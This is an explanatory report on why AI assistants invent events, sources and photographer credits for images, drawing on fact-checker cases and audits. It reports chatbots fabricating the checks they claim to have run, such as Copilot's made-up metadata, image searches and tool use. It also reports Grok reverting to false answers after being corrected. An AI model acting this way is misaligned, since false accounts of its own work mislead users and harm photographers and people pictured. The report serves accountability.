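# Why chatbots invent events, sources and photographer credits for AI-generated images

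## What an assistant can know about where an image came from

An image's provenance is who or what made it, when and where, and who first published it. An AI assistant invents provenance when it states a false origin for an image as fact, without evidence. Researchers also call this behaviour confabulation. "Assistant" here means any deployed chatbot or AI search feature that answers questions about images, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or the AI overviews in Google Lens.

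A synthetic image is one made wholly or mainly by an image generator, so no camera recorded the scene. It has no photographer and no moment of capture, yet assistants sometimes supply both. The best-documented false photographer credits are for real photographs, where the assistant gives a credit that differs from the true one. This evidence may not apply to synthetic images.

In a made-up example, a user uploads a synthetic image of a flooded street and asks where it is from. The assistant answers that the photograph shows a particular town in northern Italy on 17 May 2023, credits a named agency photographer, and says that a reverse image search confirmed all this.

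### Five claims in one answer

That reply makes five separate claims, and they can be true or false more or less independently.

1. The image is real, meaning that a camera recorded the scene. For a synthetic image this is false by definition.
2. It shows a particular event. The event may well have happened. Suppose the town did flood that week: the picture still does not record it.
3. It comes from a particular place and date. A generator can draw a recognisable town, but nobody stood there with a camera on 17 May.
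4. It has a particular source or credit line, the short note beside a published photograph that names its photographer and usually an agency. No photographer exists to name. A publisher might, since a newspaper can run a synthetic image by mistake.
5. The assistant ran certain checks, here a reverse image search, which matches the picture itself against indexed images and does not rely on a description of it. Whether this is true depends on what the software did, whatever the image is.

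A chatbot's false claim to have checked an image is easy to overlook because it looks like evidence for the rest of the answer. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review article on tests by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes an example involving a real photograph. The testers gave Microsoft's Copilot a screenshot of a news photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot claimed to have extracted the camera's metadata, which the screenshot did not contain, and to have searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex. It then credited the picture to "John Smith" and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

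An assistant that calls a synthetic image real has made a detection error, choosing wrongly between two options. If it also names an event or a person, it is inventing, because it has to pick one town out of thousands, or one person out of many more, and nothing in the image shows which is right. An assistant that mistakes the flood picture for a photograph but says it cannot tell who took it or where has made only the detection error. It has abstained on the picture's origin, which means saying that one does not know, or that the evidence does not settle the question, instead of guessing. Another assistant might correctly call the picture AI-generated and then name the wrong generator, or a social media account that never posted it. That answer would pass a real-or-fake test but still contain an invented origin, so better detection alone would not remove the problem.

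### From pixels to a sentence

An assistant that answers questions about pictures relies on a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and writes text. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) reduces nearly all such models to three steps: encoding the input as vectors (lists of numbers), reasoning over the vectors, and decoding the result into an output.

To encode an image, the software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit and divides it into small squares. Anthropic's model Claude uses squares of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 squares. Many OpenAI models use squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A network called the visual encoder then turns the squares into vectors and adjusts each vector based on the others, so that the vector for a square of brown water also reflects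 the street around it.

A connecting module has to convert these vectors into a form that a language model can use. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one such module, a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single "visual token". This token is a vector of the same size as the ones the language model uses for pieces of words. The image and the question then form one input sequence.

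The language model now writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the user's question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of the answer, then

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v, q).$$

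Once the flood answer reaches "Photo by", the next factor in the product is a probability distribution over tokens. Beginnings of names are likely to take up much of it, since names usually follow those words. The formula does not include a search of any register of photographs. The model produces a surname by the same operation that produced "brown water", even though the visual tokens support only the latter. It could also write that it does not know, and its tendency to give a name instead depends largely on training.

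Training gives a model one indirect source of knowledge about where an image came from. The Qwen Team collected image–text pairs and whole illustrated documents from the web. A famous press photograph may appear many times in such a collection next to its credit, so a model may have learned the credit. Even this is uncertain, because the team had another model rewrite captions into fuller descriptions, which might not preserve a photographer's name. A model can't have learned the origin of a picture that somebody generated last night, because the picture didn't exist during training.

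### Where true information could come from

Anything further has to reach the model through the image itself, through tools that the assistant runs, or through the conversation.

The visible scene in a real photograph can reveal a lot about where the image came from. The Tow Center tested assistants with a photograph of the floods in Valencia, Spain, that Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's assistant noticed a Spanish-style number plate, southern European building details and the muddy water, then used those clues to search for and correctly identify the place, date and photographer. Grok noticed many of the same details but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Perplexity got the photographer's name from its searches, because the scene does not show who took the picture.

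Visual clues are as easy to read in a synthetic image as in a photograph, but they are much weaker evidence of where the image came from because the generator drew them. Some generators now retrieve material from the web before drawing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of synthetic visual evidence, that this can place a real street sign in an incident that never happened. An assistant may then correctly identify the town the picture resembles but wrongly conclude that someone took the picture there.

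Text in the picture has the same weakness. A channel logo or a printed credit can identify the true source. Images from Gemini's web interface carry a small four-pointed sparkle in the lower right corner, as Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Generation*, a study of models as detectors of synthetic faces. But cropping removes the sparkle, and images from Gemini's API never have it. Current generators also produce readable lettering, so a credit in the corner of the flood picture could itself be generated.

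A photographer's name belongs in an image file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels. The usual fields come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *IPTC photo metadata properties* defines "Credit Line" as the credit that the image's supplier requires on publication, and "Date Created" as the date of the content, not of the digital file. Credit Line is a free-text field, so anyone can type anything into it.

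*Proposed Fields to Record generative AI details* (Riecks, 2025), a presentation for the IPTC's photo metadata conference, gives the organization's current advice for images made without a camera: leave the creator field empty and mark the source type as "Created using Generative AI". The IPTC standard now has a field for the name of the person who wrote the prompt, with a note that this person should not count as the image's creator. By the news trade's conventions, then, the assistant should have left the photographer's name blank.

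Content Credentials are a stronger form of metadata. They follow an open standard called C2PA and record how a file was made and edited, under a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. Their main weakness, shared by all metadata, is that they are easily lost. A screenshot is a new file that copies only what was on the screen, and social platforms often re-encode what users post, so screenshots and reposts usually arrive without the original's metadata. OpenAI's help page on provenance signals lists upload, download, editing, conversion and sharing as points where metadata can be lost.

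Even when an image's metadata survives, the model may not receive it. Anthropic states that Claude does not receive any metadata from images, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* likewise says that the model does not process original file names or metadata. An assistant can read the metadata only by running a separate tool on the file. If no such tool ran, any claim in the answer about what the metadata shows has no basis.

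A watermark is a visible or hidden signal that a generator places in the picture itself, and it can outlast the metadata. The best-known hidden watermark is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now also adds to its images. Software needs a matching detector to find it. A positive result can show that a given company's tools made or edited all or part of the image, but it does not identify the person who typed the prompt. Wu and colleagues stress that no origin signal, whether a watermark or a credential, verifies the event an image depicts.

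A negative result is harder to interpret, and the companies' guidance is not quite consistent. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that if the check finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not make or edit the image, but later acknowledges that many alterations can defeat the detector. OpenAI gives the safer interpretation that the image may predate the watermark, come from a product that does not add it, or have lost it to cropping and compression. Wu and colleagues observe that a missing watermark is equally consistent with a camera photograph and a synthetic image.

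Reverse image search compares a picture with indexed pictures. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's tests instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, but the same description can fit many pictures. An OpenAI model mistook a real photograph of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for a picture of shelling in Ukraine, because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

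True reverse image search is better at finding copies, but copies of an AI-generated image often appear with the false story. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact searched for screenshots from misleading videos. In four cases, the AI overview repeated the false claim that had circulated with the video. Google attributed the errors it could reproduce to the visual search results, not the overviews. Finding no copies also proves little. GPT-5 called a real Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated, partly on the ground that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets.

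The last source of evidence is the record of the current conversation, which is the most direct when it exists. If a user asks ChatGPT to draw a flooded street and then asks where the picture came from, the answer is in the earlier request and the call to the generator. Images stay available too; Claude, for instance, has access to every image from earlier turns. But the record covers only that conversation, and someone who doubts a viral picture usually didn't make it.

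### Why an assistant does not recognise its own company's images

In 2025 a picture circulated in the Philippines that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker facing charges in a corruption case, in Portugal. People who asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search feature, whether the picture was real got the answer that it was. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, a report for the news agency AFP, traced it to a web developer who had made it with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. They open by writing that the chatbot had generated the image itself, but this confuses two Google products. The developer used an image generator, and other people later asked a search feature about the result. There was no reason for the search feature to have a record of what the developer did.

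Often one model reads images and another generates them. On OpenAI's developer platform, a general model responds to a request for a picture by calling an image-generation tool, which selects a separate GPT Image model to produce it. Claude can read images but cannot generate them. Some research systems combine both abilities in one architecture, but *SelfThinker* (2026), a paper that builds on such systems, describes divisions within them too. The Janus models use different visual encoders for reading and generating, and BAGEL sends the tokens for each task through separate specialised parts of the network.

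Even a chatbot that generates images with its own model would not necessarily know later which images it made. Generating an image does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model keeps no record of the image once the conversation is gone. It might still recognize its own style, but the evidence for that is weak. Salamon and colleagues asked six models to judge whether individual images of faces were real or AI-generated, using 50 images from each of seven generators. Gemini 3 scored 67.8% on images from Gemini 3 and 72.1% on images from Flux.2 Pro, a competitor's generator. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored almost as well on the Gemini 3 images, at 65.8%. Across all pairings, the models had no statistically significant advantage on images from their own company (p = 0.384).

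That experiment was about whether an image was synthetic, which is an easier question than whether the model's own company had made it. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on the harder question, but for text. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a passage, and accuracy rarely rose above chance. Results for text may not carry over to images, but they give little reason to expect models to recognise their own work unaided.

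An assistant that reliably identifies its company's images is probably using a detector that somebody connected to it. Google had been watermarking images for years when it presented SynthID checking in the Gemini app as a new feature, in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The check has limits separate from the model's. Signed-in users can check roughly ten images in any 24 hours, and the check recognises SynthID only in content from Google's tools, although other companies have adopted the same watermark.

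## Reported cases from chatbots in public use

Fact-checkers and news agencies have documented most of the known cases of invented provenance. They ask a chatbot about a doubtful picture, or collect the answers it gave other people, and then trace the picture by ordinary means. In these cases, chatbots usually accepted or supplied a false story when the image was synthetic. They more often rejected a true story when the image was a real photograph, and false photographer credits appear in this second group of cases.

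### Synthetic images tied to real events

On 1 November 2025 an attacker stabbed passengers on a train from Doncaster to London, which stopped at Huntingdon in Cambridgeshire. An image soon spread online of a man lying bleeding in a carriage, with police and paramedics around him. In Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025), the fact-checkers give their reasons for calling it synthetic. The lettering on the uniforms was garbled, the seats did not match the real train's, and an account that had posted the picture appeared to confirm that it came from an AI tool. They uploaded it to Google Lens several times, and the AI overviews gave it four different origins:

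- a scene from the stabbing itself
- "a still from a BBC News report" about the stabbing
- a "promotional still" from the British television series *Trigger Point*
- a British Transport Police training exercise

The BBC answer linked to a real BBC article about the attack, but the article did not contain the picture, and Full Fact found no sign that the BBC had ever used it. Full Fact also found no evidence for the television series or the training exercise. Those two origins are invented, but they would at least lead a reader to conclude correctly that the picture does not show the attack.

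Google had blamed similar errors in August on search results that pair a picture with false text. That could explain why an overview tied the image to the stabbing, since social media posts had done the same. It explains the link to *Trigger Point* less well, because Full Fact mentions no page that had already connected the picture with the series.

Grok made a simpler mistake with the same image. When a user on X asked whether it was AI-generated, Grok replied, "No, this image appears to be a genuine photo", and added that the scene matched eyewitness accounts. It kept to this answer when someone pointed out that ChatGPT had called the image AI-generated, but later agreed with another user that it was.

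After the Huntingdon attack, a synthetic video circulated that included what looked like security-camera footage of a station platform, with a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Google Lens's overview of stills from the video identified the scene as footage of a man being pushed onto the tracks at Bond Street Underground station in 2017. That incident happened, but the real footage of it shows a different platform and a tube train.

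For *Fact check* (2025), journalists at the German international broadcaster DW gave Grok a picture of a burning aircraft hangar from a TikTok video and asked for its date, location and origin. DW strongly believes that AI generated the picture, because the aircraft have inverted tail fins and the water jets from the fire hoses make no sense. In its response and attached explanations, Grok placed the fire at a small airfield in Salisbury in England, at Denver International Airport, and at Tan Son Nhat airport in Ho Chi Minh City. All three places have had accidents or fires in recent years.

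Grok also read part of a TikTok watermark in the corner of the picture and wrote that it "supported its authenticity". The watermark showed only that the picture had passed through TikTok, and Grok noted under a "More details" tab that content there can mislead. Around the same time, Grok told users that a video of an impossibly large anaconda in the Amazon was real, although it had recognised a ChatGPT watermark that pointed to the video's true origin.

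In other cases the assistant confirmed the false story and added little or nothing to it. Google's AI Mode did this with the picture of Elizaldy Co in Portugal. Eugenio and colleagues found a similar case from the October 2025 protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, where users shared an image of men marching with flags and torches. AFP found that Google's Gemini had generated the image, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine image of the protest.

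VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) used a reverse image search to trace the Co picture to a Facebook group whose members share the prompts they use to make AI images. The Philippine fact-checkers published this finding on 13 October, a week after the first posts that presented the picture as a real sighting. An assistant that had found the same group could have answered correctly even if it could not recognize synthetic images by sight.

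Full Fact's newest collection contains many more false confirmations. In February 2026 its reporters began putting a neutrally worded question about each claim to several chatbots (three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT) shortly before publishing their own findings. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, some of them about text. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok described an AI image of burning ambulances as showing the March arson attack on a Jewish charity's vehicles in Golders Green, London. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models identified an AI-generated picture of the Earth as one from the Artemis II mission.

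One of the 39 errors covers wrong answers from three chatbots about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan against the political party Reform UK. When Full Fact asked about the image, Grok called it real, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". OpenAI objected to the trial partly because the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. A model that could not open the link would have had only the wording of the question to work from, and "the back of a bus" sounds like a guess made without seeing the picture. If the models could not open the link, their answers were still inventions, but they reveal little about how the models interpret synthetic images.

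None of these answers credits a photographer. There appears to be no well-sourced report of a chatbot crediting an AI-generated image to a specific photographer. The BBC News answer, which names a publisher, comes closest.

People put false credits on AI-generated images. Thompson (2026) examined one such picture in *Fact Check*, an article for the American site Lead Stories. It shows a uniformed man holding a rock above a migrant on a slope near Ceuta, a Spanish territory bordering Morocco. An Instagram user posted it on 3 August 2026 with the credit "Photo: Reuters". OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools, and a reverse image search returned many copies but none from Reuters. The picture closely resembled a real scene that people had filmed from several angles. A chatbot that searched for this image could find the false credit and repeat it, but Thompson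 does not report that any did.

### Real photographs with the wrong credit

Chatbots have falsely credited real news pictures to named photographers, especially pictures from Gaza in the summer of 2025. Users on X can tag Grok under a post to ask about a picture, and it answers publicly. Within about two weeks, Grok gave false origins for four photographs from Gaza in such answers. The reports are Dirga (2025), *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, and Atkinson (2025), *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, both for the Australian service AAP FactCheck; Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), *Grok, is that Gaza?*, for AFP; and Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'*.

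| Photograph | True credit | Origin that Grok gave | Photographer that Grok named | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, 23 July 2025 | Jehad Alshrafi, AP | Hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 | None reported | Atkinson |
| Girl in a crowd reaching for food, 26 July 2025 | Abdel Kareem Hana, AP | Near Mount Sinjar, Iraq, August 2014 | Rodi Said, Reuters | Dirga |
| Starving child, July 2025 | Omar al-Qattaa, AFP | Yemen, 2016 | None reported | Orsini and Mahieddine |
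| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, 2 August 2025 | Omar al-Qattaa, AFP | Amal Hussain, Yemen, 2018 | Tyler Hicks, *The New York Times* | Brussels Signal |

The chatbot's answer about Hana's picture was written like a proper caption. It began "This photo, taken by Reuters photographer Rodi Said on August 11, 2014," and went on to describe a Yazidi girl heading for the Syrian border to escape the Islamic State group. Dirga checked Said's photographs. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, and one of his pictures shows a girl of similar age and features. It is not the picture from Gaza, and neither is one by another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, with a caption that describes a Yazidi girl "fleeing the violence in the Iraqi town of Sinjar".

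Grok may therefore have loosely matched the image to similar pictures and added the details that usually accompany them. The published answers do not show whether the name came from the model's training or from a search. Grok named a real photojournalist who had worked on the event it had wrongly chosen, which makes the credit harder to dismiss than "John Smith", the name Copilot gave the Tow Center's testers.

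Al-Qattaa's picture of Mariam Dawwas was only days old when people asked about it, so a model could hardly have learned its credit in training. AFP asked a second chatbot, the French company Mistral AI's Le Chat, about the picture. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles under an agreement with the agency, but Le Chat also gave Yemen as the location of AFP's photograph.

Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that Grok's error might be partly due to its published system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. One line instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. That might make Grok more likely to contradict a newspaper, but it would not explain why another company's chatbot mistakenly placed the picture in the same country.

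A similar case in 2026 involved a photograph from Iran. On 28 February a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported that around 170 people had died, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News matched the burial site to satellite imagery of Minab's cemetery and found the photograph on Reuters' website, credited to an Iranian government media department and the West Asian News Agency.

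The Guardian reported in March 2026 that Gemini had placed the graves in Turkey and Grok had placed them in Jakarta. When challenged, Gemini kept naming new places. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), Grok also wrongly linked genuine footage of the aftermath at the school to the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan.

### How the false answers resemble one another

Nearly all of these answers draw on real events. Airfields in Salisbury and Denver have had emergencies, Yemen had a famine, and Yazidis fled from Sinjar. A reader who looks up the event will find it and may take this as support for the claim about the picture.

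The assistants chose events differently for the two kinds of image, however. For synthetic images, they often named the event in the news that week, which was also the one named in the posts that spread the picture. For the Gaza photographs, they named an older crisis of the same type instead of the current one. Grok attributed two photographs by different photographers to Yemen in 2016. The posts in question had described the Gaza photographs correctly, so the assistants were not simply repeating the text around a picture.

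The answers also contain more detail than the question requires. In Full Fact's 2026 trial, ChatGPT said that a real video of a fire in Glasgow "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024" and showed a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. Such specific details suggest that somebody has compared two pieces of footage.

Neither such detail nor a confident tone shows whether an answer is true. On 28 July 2025, Grok briefly gave the correct origin of the picture of the girl reaching for food, which Abdel Kareem Hana photographed in Gaza City on 26 July. The false version, which named Rodi Said, gave the same kinds of detail with the same confidence.

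Repeating a question often changes the answer. In August 2025, Full Fact ran stills from misleading videos through Google Lens and found that the AI overviews changed with each search, even for the same still. One video, almost certainly AI-generated, supposedly showed Russian warplanes that Ukraine had destroyed. An overview for one frame described damaged aircraft, "possibly Russian". Overviews for other frames identified several F-82 Twin Mustangs, a plane the US Air Force retired in 1953.

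Full Fact found an even wider gap between descriptions of footage from the military video game *Arma 3*, which was neither AI-generated nor recorded by a camera. Of two frames a few moments apart, one was described as an air-defence gun shooting at incoming projectiles and the other as a SpaceX rocket taking off.

Smaller variations can be more deceptive. In DW's August *Fact check* (2025), Grok dates the supposed picture of the Yazidi girl to 10 August 2014 and puts her on a truck. The answer that credits Rodi Said gives 11 August. A reader who saw both answers might dismiss the different dates as a slip and take the agreement on everything else as confirmation.

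Telling a chatbot that it was wrong did not reliably correct it. Grok identified Hana's photograph correctly after other users had objected and added context notes, but the next day it again called the image "confirmed" as a Yazidi girl in Iraq. When challenged about the picture of Mariam Dawwas, Grok first replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It then acknowledged the error, but a day later it said the picture came from Yemen. Brussels Signal reports that when the French politician Aymeric Caron sent Grok proof of the true source, it replied that its first response had been correct and that the later references concerned "a different photo". Gemini, when asked about the Minab graves, replaced one false location with another.

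Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that correcting a chatbot does not change its training data or fine-tuning, so the correction does not carry over to the next user's question.

In Full Fact's trial, new material on the web worked better than argument at correcting the models, but it did not always work. After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair window, every model that had got the picture wrong corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model also came to reject the Artemis II picture, drawing on Full Fact's article. But two other Gemini models still described that picture as real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

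### Who is harmed

When a chatbot credits the wrong person, it takes the photographer's name off the work. Chatbots also wrongly placed pictures by Hana, Alshrafi and al-Qattaa in Yemen or Iraq, so the photographers lost credit for recording what was happening in Gaza. Photographers who are falsely credited have reason to object too, since users cited Rodi Said's name to support a claim he had not made. The reports do not measure any loss of income or reputation, so the size of this harm is unknown.

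The consequences for people who posted the pictures are better documented. Caron faced accusations of spreading disinformation for sharing a genuine photograph of Mariam Dawwas. After Grok placed al-Qattaa's earlier picture in Yemen, readers accused the newspaper *Libération*, which had published it, of manipulation. DW found that users repeating Grok's answer had flooded the replies to US senator Bernie Sanders's post of the photograph of Yazan Abu Ful.

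Grok itself sometimes accused people of spreading misinformation. An X account correctly described Hana's photograph as showing a girl in Gaza, in a post viewed more than five million times. A user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account was a propagandist. Grok said the picture was from 2014 and that the "misattribution spreads misinformation, aligning with propaganda tactics", but called the intent unclear.

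In June 2025, people claimed that photographs California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted of troops in Los Angeles were from Afghanistan. PolitiFact traced the claim partly to ChatGPT and found that Grok had also given inaccurate answers. A user who had posted a screenshot to support the claim later wrote that it was "now clear" the photographs were not from Afghanistan.

People misattributed photographs long before they could ask a chatbot, so a false claim that resembles a chatbot's answer may not have come from one. In India, the lawyer Shashank Shekhar Jha told a Congress party spokesperson and the journalist Rajdeep Sardesai that their pictures of the Minab graves came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply to the spokesperson had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News wrote about it. The claim resembles Grok's answer about Jakarta, but Alt News does not say where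 Jha got it.

When a chatbot gives a false origin for a real photograph, it misidentifies the people in it or denies their situation. Mariam Dawwas weighed 25 kilograms before the war and nine when al-Qattaa photographed her, according to her mother. Grok misidentified her as a different child, photographed in another country seven years earlier. DW reports that many people used such answers to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than the news suggested.

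*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the same burden in Minab, where bereaved families had to prove that their children's graves were real after some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called the photograph AI-generated. The essay is about denial in general and does not examine chatbot answers. It helps explain why a confident wrong answer about a war photograph matters, because the initial disbelief has already spread by the time a correction appears.

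Synthetic images can cause the opposite harm by giving real people a past they did not have. The web developer who made the picture of Co told AFP that he had done it "for fun". It drew more than a million views, and he added an "AI generated" label after he saw how widely people were sharing it. NDTV's *AI, Manipulated Images Falsely Link Some US Politicians With Epstein* reported that fake pictures showed New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a child with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two of them also included Mamdani's mother, the filmmaker Mira Nair. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones posted one, which drew more than 1.5 million views, and claimed that Grok had called it real. The only evidence of Grok's role is Jones's claim, but his post shows how people can use a chatbot's verdict as an endorsement whether or not anyone checks it.

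### Why these cases give no error rate

Fact-checkers choose pictures that are already causing trouble, and they have little reason to write an article when a chatbot gets one right. Grok probably also appears more often than its share of errors justifies, because its replies on X are public and searchable, while usually only the company and one user can see an answer from ChatGPT. DW cited estimates of around 6.7 million daily users for Grok in August 2025. With that many users, Grok could produce a few dozen bad answers whether it was usually right or usually wrong.

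An altered photograph circulated after Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) leads with Grok, which repeatedly called the picture authentic. The headline omits the other three chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot abstained, saying that there was not enough evidence. One chatbot in four failed on a single edited photograph, so neither the headline nor that figure supports a general conclusion about chatbots.

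Full Fact's trial was more systematic because its reporters asked the questions routinely instead of waiting for complaints. But its article reports 39 errors without giving the total number of answers. The error rate would be about 20% if there were 200 answers, but about 1% if there were 4,000. Several of the 39 errors also involve more than one model.

It is also uncertain how well the trial represents what ordinary users saw. Full Fact reached the models through an API, which is meant for software developers, and both OpenAI and Google said that this differs from their consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website they were "consistently debunked". These are reasonable objections to treating the 39 errors as a measure of the apps. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when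 articles debunking the claims were already online for a chatbot to find, so the result does not show how the website would have answered when the pictures first appeared.

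## Audits that count how often assistants get it wrong

Measuring an error rate properly requires a set of questions fixed in advance and a record of every answer, right or wrong. Since 2025, a few newsrooms and research groups have tested assistants in roughly this way. One audit found fully correct answers only 5% of the time, and another found failure rates of up to 95%. The two audits tested different abilities on different material, and neither measured how often assistants invent provenance.

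### Tracing real photographs

The Tow Center's August 2025 audit is the best source of numbers on photographer credits, and it used only real pictures. The testers chose ten photographs of news events that often attract misinformation, all taken by photojournalists from prominent agencies. They tested seven models: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and the newer GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked each model whether the picture was real and for its location, date and source. A fact-checker could have found all of this fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

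An answer counted as correct only if it had the location, the date and the photographer right. Of 280 answers, 14 did.

Most of the models did worse than this average. CJR reports that GPT-5 succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If the testers divided the queries evenly, each model answered 40, and GPT-5 must have given at least 11 of the 14 correct answers. The other six models together then gave at most three correct answers to 240 queries. Perplexity's answer about the Valencia flood was one of them, and its Pro Search mode got none of the other nine photographs right.

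GPT-5 probably did better because it sometimes had better evidence. It occasionally seemed to run a true reverse image search, and could then give the address of a page that contained the picture.

The models got the location right most often, then the date, and the photographer least often. This order makes sense because a recognisable place can suggest a date if something newsworthy happened there, but it doesn't reveal who took the picture. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat had also found that several OpenAI models, including o4-mini-high, were better than Google Lens at working out where a picture was taken.

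One error could also lead to others. One of the ten photographs, by Gregorio Borgia of the AP, shows Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025. Most of the models recognised the Vatican but mistook Leo for an earlier pope, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, which led them to the wrong date and photographer. CJR suspects, but isn't certain, that the models' training data contained far more pictures of the earlier popes.

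Copilot's "John Smith" answer came from this audit. Besides the metadata and the image searches, Copilot claimed to have used Shadow Finder, a Bellingcat tool that narrows down a location from the shadows in a picture, and to have confirmed the credit in the US Copyright Office's public records. It called this a "multi-method analysis" and dated the photograph to 23 June 2025. According to CJR, Copilot generated entire provenance reports with made-up tools, coordinates and sources, and models misdescribed their own steps multiple times. CJR gives no count of these false claims, so the audit doesn't show how common they are.

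Every model also wrongly labelled at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. The usual reason given was that no news organisation had published the picture, which was false in every case. Sometimes a model accepted a screenshot of a photograph as real but rejected a downloaded copy, or the other way round.

Some of the chatbots have a slower research mode, such as "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking". Turning on these modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. Models were more likely to decline or express uncertainty with Deep Research off. That is better for photographer credits, because each extra wrong answer puts a false name on somebody's work.

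All ten photographs had a correct credit that a search could find, so the audit can't show how often these models would name a photographer for a synthetic image. They might do so less often if they recognised the image as synthetic, or more often because no search could find a correct name.

### Recognising synthetic videos

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested whether chatbots could recognize AI-generated videos. Its analysts used OpenAI's generator Sora to make 20 videos, each based on a false claim that had spread online. Sora puts a small logo on its videos that moves around the frame, and the analysts used a free online tool to remove it from a copy of each video. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version (Chomnalez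 and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*).

| Chatbot | Failures without watermark | Failures with watermark | Tests in which it disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 | 10% |

The chatbots relied heavily on the logo to recognize AI-generated images. When it was visible, they usually cited it as evidence and then listed other signs, such as distortions and unnatural lighting. Those signs were presumably still there after the analysts removed the logo, but the chatbots rarely recognized the images from them alone. The logo also seemed to prompt the chatbots to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the underlying claim.

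Grok once mistook the watermark of the video generator Sora for the name of a news outlet. One of the watermarked videos was about a false claim that Pakistan had transferred ten Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. Grok replied that it "appears to be a news segment from Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. This is the clearest example of an invented source for synthetic material among the audits' published examples.

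In other failures, the chatbots added supporting details. One video without a watermark appeared to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the incident at the US–Mexico border and said that news sources confirmed it or were consistent with it. All three chatbots also accepted a fake video of a Delta employee throwing a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. NewsGuard did not count how many failures included an invented place or source and how many only called the video real.

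NewsGuard's failure rates also include answers in which a chatbot declined to judge, because those answers did not tell users the video was AI-generated. For example, when NewsGuard asked about a video on a supposed Italian bill that would require written consent before sex, Gemini said that it was "unable to run a direct AI generation detection scan" on video files. Counting refusals as failures is a fair way to measure detection, but it is too harsh as a measure of false statements, because a chatbot that declines has not told the user anything untrue. The low disclosure rates suggest that refusals were uncommon, although a chatbot can decline without explaining why.

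The sample is also small. The 40 answers cover only 20 videos, and two answers about the same video are not independent tests. Grok and Gemini were seven answers apart, a gap that as few as four videos could produce. I am therefore wary of the ranking, but not of the finding that all three usually failed.

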